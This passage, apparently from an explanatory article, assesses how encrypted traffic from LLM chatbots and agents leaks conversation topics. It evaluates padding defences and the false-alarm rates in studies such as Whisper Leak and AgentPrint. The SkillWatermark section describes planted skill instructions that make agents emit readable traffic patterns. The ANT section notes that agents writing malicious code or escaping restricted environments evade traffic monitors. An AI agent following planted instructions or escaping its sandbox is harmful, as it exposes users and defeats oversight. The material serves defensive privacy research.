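That seems too pessimistic for a good password. Suppose it is five words chosen at random from a list of 2,048, which allows 36 quadrillion combinations. If the list has equal numbers of words of each length from three to eight letters, an observer who knows all five lengths still has about 341 candidates for each word, or 4.6 trillion combinations in all. A short password or a familiar phrase would be much less safe.

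### A hundred topics and unfamiliar questions

Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt conversations from their larger GPT-4o test, which covered 100 types of contract clause. By the same 50% standard, the attack succeeded on 97.9% of conversations with the chatbot and, apparently, 87.6% of those with the API. The attack had little data on the rarest types, since there were fewer than one hundredth as many clauses about books as about governing law. The quality of the reconstructions fell at first as the types became less common, then levelled off.

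The team also looked at the 5% of conversations least like anything in the store. These scored lower than the others but still averaged around 50%, and the attack improved on the retrieved text by about as much as usual.

"Unfamiliar" has a narrow meaning here, because even the least familiar samples were contract clauses of a known type. Someone using a general chatbot might ask about a divorce, a rash and a broken dishwasher, and an attacker's collection of contract clauses would not help with any of them. Zhang and colleagues combined the medical and legal topics in one classifier, which raised the error rate by only half a percentage point. But questionnaires and contract clauses are easy to tell apart, so this is weak evidence that the attack would work on conversations about anything.

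Reconstructions also got worse as texts grew longer, because early mistakes led to later ones. The main results cover at most 300 tokens per text.

The tests with network noise measured only whether the attacker could identify the topic. With 10% of packets removed and 10% swapped, accuracy on medical topics stayed at 98% for DeepSeek's chatbot but fell to 16% for the one built on GPT-4o. Noise would probably disrupt rebuilding the text even more, because a single missing token length would cause every later token to be matched to the wrong length.

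### One conversation in 10,000

Whisper Leak projects how well an observer could find a rare subject in a large amount of traffic. McDonald and Bar Or measured how many money-laundering questions and how many unrelated ones each classifier flagged in their main experiment, then calculated the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations per money-laundering one. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that the classifier could catch 20% of the money-laundering conversations without flagging any unrelated ones. For eight of them, it could catch 50% without doing so.

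McDonald and Bar Or conclude in their blog post that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people asking about a sensitive subject. Whether this is true depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. If R is the recall, F the false-alarm rate and N the number of unrelated conversations per target, then

precision = R / (R + N × F)

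Suppose an observer records 100,000 unrelated conversations and 10 about money laundering. At 10% recall, the classifier finds one of the 10. If it also flags one of the 100,000 others, half of its flags are wrong (50% precision), even though that error rate would be negligible in most experiments.

A test has to be very large to rule out such a low rate. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no mistakes on n conversations, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. McDonald and Bar Or used at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, so even a perfect result could not rule out a rate of 1 in 3,900. At 20% recall, that rate would mean a precision of about 7%.

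The real test was probably smaller. McDonald and Bar Or do not state how many unrelated conversations they kept for testing, but their results suggest 2,343, about a fifth of the total. For four models, projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, where about nine in ten flags would be wrong. A single false alarm among 2,343 conversations gives exactly this figure, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) is 10.5%, so one mistake apparently caused the whole drop. Even with no false alarms among 2,343 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 780.

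The next table shows the precision at 20% recall for several false-alarm rates. Its columns give the number of unrelated conversations for each target.

| False-alarm rate | 10 per target | 100 per target | 10,000 per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 17% |
| 1 in 3,900 | 99% | 89% | 7% |
| 1 in 780 | 94% | 61% | 1.5% |

The true rates may well be lower than 1 in 780 for the most vulnerable models. The experiment cannot distinguish an observer who is nearly always right from one who is nearly always wrong. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge in their paper that the figures are extrapolations and recommend a conservative reading. In their blog post they also call the figures projections, but they promise "no false alarms", which the data cannot support.

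Even 7% precision could be useful to an observer, because it would narrow a search from 10,000 conversations to 14. A police force might be willing to investigate 14 people to find one, which would put the other 13 under suspicion for something they had never discussed. The observer can also raise the precision by watching a smaller group in which the subject is more common. At a newspaper or law firm where one conversation in 100 concerns the subject, 89% of the conversations flagged by the same classifier would be about it.

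For some services, projected precision was low even at low recall. Against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the attack had an AUPRC of 83.5%, but its projected precision was 0.4% at 5% recall. An observer would have to check about 250 flagged conversations to find one target.

### The debate over website fingerprinting

Website fingerprinting is a similar attack, in which an observer tries to recognise which page someone is visiting through Tor. Researchers have argued for years about whether it works outside the laboratory. In early experiments, the observer achieved high accuracy but only had to choose among a short list of sites. Later experiments added pages that the observer wasn't looking for, and false alarms became the main difficulty. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) cites earlier findings that imprecise attacks generally fail when there are many such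 pages.

Laboratory traffic is also more uniform than real traffic. An automated browser loads one page at a time, while real users open several tabs and leave videos running. Real users also have different browsers and network speeds, and an observer often can't tell where one page ends and the next begins. In 2022, Cherubin and colleagues tested an attack on traffic from real Tor users and found it effective only when the observer was looking for a small number of sites.

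Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They ran a guard relay, the first computer that a Tor user's traffic passes through, and used real visitors' traffic as the background. They generated the visits to 103 target pages themselves so that they could check the attacks' guesses. With ten background visits for every target, the best attack had 96% precision and 92% recall. Cherubin and colleagues had trained their classifier on traffic from the far end of the Tor network, which Shadbeh and colleagues consider an unnecessary handicap for the attacker.

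That result supports the idea that traffic analysis can work under real conditions, but a ratio of ten to one is much easier for an attacker than 10,000 to one. In another test, the same attack found 90% of target visits with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. By the formula above, its precision would be about 95% at ten to one and below 2% at 10,000 to one. Shadbeh and colleagues also found that performance fell rapidly when they raised the ratio to 1,000 to one.

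They are also more careful with small numbers than McDonald and Bar Or. When a classifier makes fewer than ten false alarms, they calculate an upper limit for the false alarm rate and report the lower precision that follows. The perfect scores in the Whisper Leak projection would have been lower under this rule.

The most relevant finding for chatbots concerns timing. Shadbeh and colleagues trained classifiers on traffic from a computer in Australia and tested them on traffic from Canada:

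| Attack | Main information used | Recall in a standard laboratory test | Recall when trained in Australia and tested in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | Direction of each cell | 94% | 92% |
| Tik-Tok | Direction and timing | 90% | 84% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | Timing and volume | 96% | 3% |
| Holmes | Timing and volume | 93% | 0.4% |

The two attacks that relied most on timing were among the best in the laboratory but useless on a different network. They worked again when the training data included traffic from both networks.

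When a chatbot's answer is padded, an observer also has to rely mainly on timing, along with the number of messages. Nearly all the messages travel in the same direction, so the observer can't use direction as Deep Fingerprinting does. McDonald and Bar Or collected all their traffic on cloud machines and did not test a classifier trained on one network against traffic from another. An attack on padded traffic might therefore lose much of its accuracy on a home or café connection. A determined observer could avoid this by collecting training data in the same café, but an internet provider with customers across a country would need examples from many kinds of connection.

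### What would make attacks stronger

More training data would help an eavesdropper, as it did in the Whisper Leak experiments, and companies do little to stop someone from asking a chatbot thousands of questions. McDonald said on the podcast that collecting the Whisper Leak data for one model took about a week on a rented machine.

Longer conversations might also help an eavesdropper. Whisper Leak tested one question and one answer at a time, whereas a person worried about a legal problem will usually ask several related questions. The classifier often didn't need a complete answer. In demonstrations, it recognised the topic of money laundering while the text was still arriving, so it must have used more than the answer's total length.

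An eavesdropper could gain the most by observing the same person repeatedly. Suppose a classifier has 20% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 3,900, and one user in 10,000 is interested in the target subject. The observer records ten conversations per user and investigates only people with at least two flags. Someone who discusses the subject in all ten conversations has a 62% chance of reaching two flags, while someone who never discusses it has a chance of about 1 in 340,000. About 95% of the users investigated would be interested in the subject, whereas only 7% of individual flagged conversations would be about it.

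This calculation overstates what an observer could learn. It assumes that someone discusses the same sensitive subject in all ten conversations, which few people do. It also assumes that false alarms are independent, but an accountant who regularly asks about tax law may set off the same one every week. Still, averaging over many conversations is the most plausible way to turn a weak signal into a strong one, and internet providers are well placed to do it.

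An observer can also store traffic now and analyse it later with a better classifier, so padding introduced in 2025 does not protect conversations recorded in 2024. It is very difficult to find out whether anyone has used such an attack, because recording traffic leaves no sign on the user's device or the company's servers. Bar Or said in an interview that nobody can know whether they were affected. The absence of a confirmed case would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has used the attack.

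### What would make attacks weaker

Real conversations are much more varied than those in the Whisper Leak experiments, where presumably few of the unrelated questions were on topics similar to money laundering. During testing, Bar Or tried questions about money and about laundering machines, and the classifier correctly flagged neither. Questions about tax evasion or bank fraud would be a harder test, because the answers would probably resemble those about money laundering.

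The observer also has to know in advance what to look for. A classifier trained to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering would not help find people who plan to attend a protest. "Political dissent" covers thousands of questions, and the observer would have to collect examples of a good share of them in every relevant language.

Randomness in the model's wording offers little protection. When McDonald and Bar Or raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 in small steps, the attack became at most slightly less accurate, and even that drop could easily have been due to chance.

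Changes to the models are a bigger obstacle. Each model needs its own classifier, and Carlini and Nasr's classifier for GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month. Companies now release models so often that an observer would have to collect new data almost continuously. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorised AI software on their own computers, notes that traffic analysis needs a recording point on the network and separate training for each provider, and that it yields only a probable answer.

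Finding out which model someone is using may not be hard, however. Pouryousef and colleagues correctly identified the model behind a response 97.7% of the time when choosing among ten open models, and 92% of the time among 20. Packet bursts differed so much between models that even two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model were easy to tell apart. In a separate test, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93% to 70%, so a model's traffic pattern depends partly on what the user asks.

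### A benchmark from 2026

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is also the closest recent equivalent to the earlier topic experiments. They wrote 60 prompts of six kinds, including summaries, programming, mathematics and technical explanations, and sent each one 100 times to each model. They then tested the classifier on prompts that weren't in its training data.

The requests alone revealed a good deal. Requests for a summary contained the text to be summarised, so they were typically ten times as large as most others. The classifier found the right category 52% of the time using only the request, compared with 17% for guessing. It was right 67% of the time using only the response, which is lower than the 77% in the paper's abstract but a better measure of what the response reveals.

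The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics, where answers are also step-by-step and arrive at a similar pace. This suggests that it detected the form of an answer more than its subject. An observer who can tell code from a summary doesn't know whether the summary is of a medical report or a football match.

These results are weak evidence about commercial services. The models were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server without padding or batching. Every prompt also belonged to one of the six categories, so the classifier never had to rule out irrelevant conversations. The benchmark confirms that unprotected streams still leak in 2026, but it doesn't test the defences providers introduced in 2025.

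### Why the researchers disagree

McDonald and Bar Or think that padding has probably reduced the risk on Azure to a level that is no longer practical. Zhang and colleagues think that existing defences fail. The two teams have different attackers in mind:

| | McDonald and Bar Or | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Padded, from Azure to its customer | Unpadded, sometimes with grouped tokens |
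| What the observer knows | Nothing about the user or application | The application and its list of topics |
| What the observer wants | One rare subject among all others | The topic and text of every conversation |
| Main difficulty | False alarms | Choosing between similar conversations |

Both could therefore be right. An observer who knows that a clinic's chatbot deals with ten diseases doesn't have to rule out 10,000 unrelated conversations. If the chatbot sends unpadded tokens to its users, this observer will usually learn the disease and often much of the answer. Azure's padding doesn't protect that connection. It may work well against an internet provider searching for a rare subject, which needs an extremely low false-alarm rate.

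But it is hard to tell from McDonald and Bar Or's own figures how much of the safety comes from the padding. The AUPRC for padded traffic from gpt-4o-mini was 92.9%, close to the best unpadded score for that model in their main experiment, 93.4%. The projected precision for the unpadded traffic was 100% at 5% recall but only 2.3% at 10% recall. If such results are too poor to be practical, the unpadded service was already fairly safe from mass surveillance. But some observers would be content to catch one target in 20, and the padded service may still be at risk from them.

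McDonald and Bar Or were also more cautious on the podcast than in their blog post. McDonald called padding cheap and easy to add but not "a perfect solution", and advised providers to also send tokens in batches of about ten. McDonald argued that models now write so quickly that users would hardly notice the batching.

Neither team measured a targeted attack on a padded connection, where the attacker has a short list of possible topics and a classifier that uses timing. An observer of a padded medical chatbot might do much better than the internet provider, since a false-alarm rate of 1% would hardly matter.

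Measuring the risk of mass surveillance would mainly take more data. To show that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to test it on about 300,000 unrelated conversations without getting a false alarm. At the pace of the Whisper Leak experiment, collecting those conversations would take about 14 weeks on one rented machine, or about a week on 14.

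## Do the defences protect AI agents?

The defences probably protect agents less well than chats. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a web search or a code editor. Padding and batching disguise the text that the model streams, but neither hides the pattern of requests, pauses and downloads that the steps produce. On ChatGPT, which appears to use both defences, researchers could usually tell which of 50 agents someone was using.

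### What the extra steps add

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and found the same loop in all of them. The model chooses an action, and the agent carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action.

Suppose someone asks an agent on their laptop to find a nearby clinic that treats shingles. The model's provider pads each token as OpenAI did in the GPT-5 stream, so every message is about 290 bytes. The other sizes in this table are invented but plausible.

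| Step | What the agent does | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the question and gets back a search command | A 2-kilobyte request, then 40 equal messages |
| 2 | Runs the search | A short exchange with a search service |
| 3 | Sends the results to the model, which picks a page | A 20-kilobyte request, then 30 equal messages |
| 4 | Downloads the page | A connection to the clinic's website |
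| 5 | Sends the page to the model, which writes the answer | A 60-kilobyte request, then 400 equal messages |

The padding hides every word the model writes, but not the number of model calls, the length of each reply or the time between calls. It doesn't change the requests, so their sizes show roughly how much the agent has just read. Batching would reduce the number of messages but change little else.

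What an observer can see also depends on where the agent runs. When agents run on the provider's servers, as ChatGPT's agents do, the observer normally sees steps 2 and 4 only as pauses. An agent on the user's computer exposes those steps directly. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The model's provider runs Claude Code's web searches, so most of the search traffic is with the provider, but when Claude Code opens a specific page, the user's computer itself looks up the site's address and downloads the page.

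Agents also produce far more traffic than chats. The average run in the ANT dataset had about 13 steps, 89 connections and 33 megabytes of data, compared with about 115 kilobytes for a padded 400-token answer.

### Visits to other websites

An eavesdropper can infer a user's question from the list of sites an agent visits, without using the model's traffic. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that run on the user's machine and gather information from the web. These agents visited 70 to 140 domains per question in quick succession. An internet provider can often read the domain names because computers commonly send them unencrypted, first when looking them up and again when opening a secure connection.

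The team trained a language model to guess the prompt from which domains the agent visited and when. The guesses recovered over 73% of the prompt's purpose and subject matter, according to the team's own measure of similarity, which is not the share of prompts guessed correctly. Over several sessions, the attack also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, and it still worked when 40% of the visits were hidden.

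Padding the model's answers can't stop this leak because it occurs on connections to other companies' servers. Jeong and colleagues tried sending decoy prompts and steering the agent towards general-purpose sites. These measures made the attack 29% less effective on average, with little loss in the quality of the agent's work. The attack assumes the user has no VPN, which would hide the domain names from a local observer.

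### Recognising agents on ChatGPT

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built an attack called AgentPrint and tested it on 50 popular "GPTs" on ChatGPT's live website. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people customise for a purpose, such as drawing diagrams or finding research papers.

The team wrote 150 prompts for each GPT and had an automated browser send them. They divided each traffic recording into 1,800 equal time slices and counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. They then trained a neural network to recognise the GPTs from these counts.

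Some patterns are visible even without a classifier. A GPT that makes images sends a short description, pauses while it generates the image, and then causes a large burst of data. A GPT that draws diagrams writes out a layout, calls an outside service and waits a long time for the result. Plain conversation produces a fairly even flow of data.

The table gives the F1 score averaged over the 50 GPTs. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Random guessing would score about 0.02.

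| What the observer records | Only the 50 GPTs | Other GPTs included |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the browser's traffic | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The browser's other traffic helped because some GPTs send users to distinctive outside sites. A separate classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as analysing a document or creating an image. The paper reports its F1 score as 0.924 in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix.

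These results probably include the effect of real defences. Zhang, Deng and colleagues write that providers often combine tokens and pad each packet to a multiple of, for example, 32 bytes, and the NetEcho researchers found both practices on ChatGPT. But AgentPrint has no comparison with unprotected traffic, so it doesn't show how much the defences helped. Its main text suggests dummy packets, batching and traffic shaping as remedies but gives no figures for them.

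The scores may be higher than an observer would achieve in ordinary use. The team left out GPTs that used no tools, and GPTs that mostly wrote plain text were the hardest to identify. The dataset also had only 428 recordings of GPTs other than the 50 targets, compared with 7,311 of the targets, whereas ChatGPT had some 755,000 GPTs in October 2024. An observer looking for one rare medical GPT would face many more chances of a false alarm.

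### From agents to occupations

Just knowing which agent someone uses can reveal personal information about them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues had a language model assess 12,432 GPTs with more than 1,000 conversations each. The model classified 3,184 of them as pointing directly to a user's occupation, 110 to a health condition and 25 to a political orientation.

The team also tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they used. They matched each GPT to work activities in a US government database, then ranked broad occupational groups by how well each group fitted the person's GPTs. The right group was among the top three for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 69.1% of 49 real people.

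The result for real people is weaker than it looks. The 49 participants each chose five GPTs from a list of 55, and the researchers added errors to imitate AgentPrint's mistakes instead of recording the participants' traffic. Thirty-three participants were managers, technologists or clerical and service workers, so guessing those three groups every time would have included the right one for 67%. The first guess is better evidence because it was right for 46%, whereas always guessing "manager" would have been right for 27%.

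### Teams of agents

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues comes closest to distinguishing what padding could and could not hide. Besides 60,000 conversations with ten models, it includes teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. The observer sees the traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents.

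The abstract reports accuracies of up to 90.7% for identifying the agents' task and 97.7% for identifying the model, based on 2,838 team runs. The detailed results are lower, at 86.0% for the task and 95.7% for the model, and the methods section reports 3,970 usable recordings of teams. Guessing would identify the task 10% of the time.

The researchers then withheld all direct measures of packet size and data volume from the classifier, so it had to rely on features such as timing, idle periods and the order of events. The table shows its accuracy for two ways of organising the team of agents.

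| Information available | All agents talk to each other | A central planner coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| No sizes or data volumes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| All features, but only one agent's traffic | 66.5% | 78.0% |

Hiding packet sizes would therefore help a good deal, but the observer would still identify the task more than half the time. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that padding packet sizes alone would not conceal what agents are doing.

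Existing padding would probably protect agents less than the middle row suggests, because it covers only the model's replies. Features of the agents' requests made up seven of the ten most useful features when all the agents talked to each other, and five when a planner coordinated them. To hide these features, the agent's own software would have to pad its requests, or the provider would have to supply software that does.

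The attack also depends on knowing how the team is organised. A classifier using all features was 83% accurate when tested on the arrangement it was trained on, but only 52% accurate when the arrangement changed.

The team tested only two countermeasures, rewording the prompt and changing the temperature, and only against attacks that identify the model in ordinary conversations. Changing the temperature lowered the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to between 75.0% and 88.8%, and rewording lowered it more. An attacker could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by also training on altered prompts and settings. Neither change removes the pauses and repeated calls that reveal an agent.

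The agents all used the same small model, which ran without padding on the researchers' own server, as in the benchmark's other tests. Their traffic never left the machine, so it lacked the delays of a real network, and every run belonged to one of the ten known types. The figures are good evidence that an agent's workflow leaks, but not of how often an eavesdropper would succeed against a commercial service.

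### What current classifiers miss

ANT uses commercial models, and its results are more mixed. Li, Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether companies could check what their employees' agents were doing without reading the content. They recorded 3,114 runs of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and tested 13 existing traffic classifiers.

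All 13 classifiers were over 90% accurate at separating harmful tasks from harmless ones, but labelling every run harmless would also have been 90.4% accurate, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were harmful. Seven of the classifiers missed more than half of the harmful runs. Attacks on a website were easy to spot because they caused unusual network activity. Four classifiers found nearly all of these attacks but none of the cases where an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment, since both look much like ordinary programming.

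The classifiers also had trouble with finer distinctions. The best was 72.7% accurate at choosing among five broad kinds of work, and it often confused answering general questions with checking scientific evidence. For individual steps, such as searching or writing code, accuracy was between 35.5% and 46.2%, with 47 categories to choose from. About a quarter of the steps were searches, so even the lower figure is better than always guessing "search", though not by much.

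To find out where the information came from, the team retrained eight of the classifiers on different parts of the traffic. Training on only the calls to the model raised average accuracy at recognising the kind of work by 5.6 points, apparently because the other traffic added noise. Training on everything except those calls lowered it by only 4.3 points.

That second result implies a limit on how well any defence on the model's connection could protect these agents. Even if padding, batching and traffic shaping made that connection completely uninformative, the classifiers could still reach accuracies between 39% and 63% using the agents' other traffic. A real observer might do better, because Li, Gao and colleagues hid the sites' addresses from the classifiers.

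### Patterns planted on purpose

An attacker can also make an agent's traffic easier to interpret. Many agents accept "skills", add-on packages of instructions that anyone can publish. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWatermark*, showed that innocent-looking instructions in a skill can make the agent behave differently depending on what the user mentions. Someone watching the network can then look for the resulting traffic pattern, even through a VPN. Unlike ordinary eavesdropping, this attack requires the user to install the skill.

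The researchers recognised the planted pattern in 98.8% of the recordings that contained it and wrongly flagged 8% of those that didn't. If one session in 100 used such a skill, only about 11% of the flagged sessions would actually have used it. The researchers did not measure how accurately an observer could use the whole attack to learn something private about the user.

They did not test padding or batching. Padding individual tokens would do little to hide a signal carried by the length of a whole answer or by a pause. Stopping it would take something closer to constant-rate sending, or reviewers who check how a skill affects traffic. Such review would be hard because skills that influence traffic in some way, usually unintentionally, already account for about 68% of installations on ClawHub, a public marketplace.

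### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have recorded the same agent tasks with and without a provider's padding or batching. AgentPrint probably attacked protected traffic but had no unprotected traffic to compare it with. Some of the ANT recordings may also have been padded, because OpenAI's API pads by default, but the benchmark combines the results for all agents, so they don't show whether padding helped.

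Testing whether padding protects an agent would be fairly easy. Researchers could run the same tasks through OpenAI's API with `include_obfuscation` padding on and off, then train a new classifier on the traffic from each setting. Collecting the whole ANT dataset cost $2,176.50, so a comparison of one agent should cost less. Recording the model's connection separately from the agent's other traffic would also show whether the padding failed or the agent leaked the same information elsewhere.

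Stronger defences need testing on agents too, because designs that work for chat may not work for agents. A constant rate of 3 kilobytes a second is enough for a streamed answer, but the 60-kilobyte request in the clinic example would take 20 seconds to send at that rate. A faster rate would shorten the wait but waste more data while the agent was using a tool.
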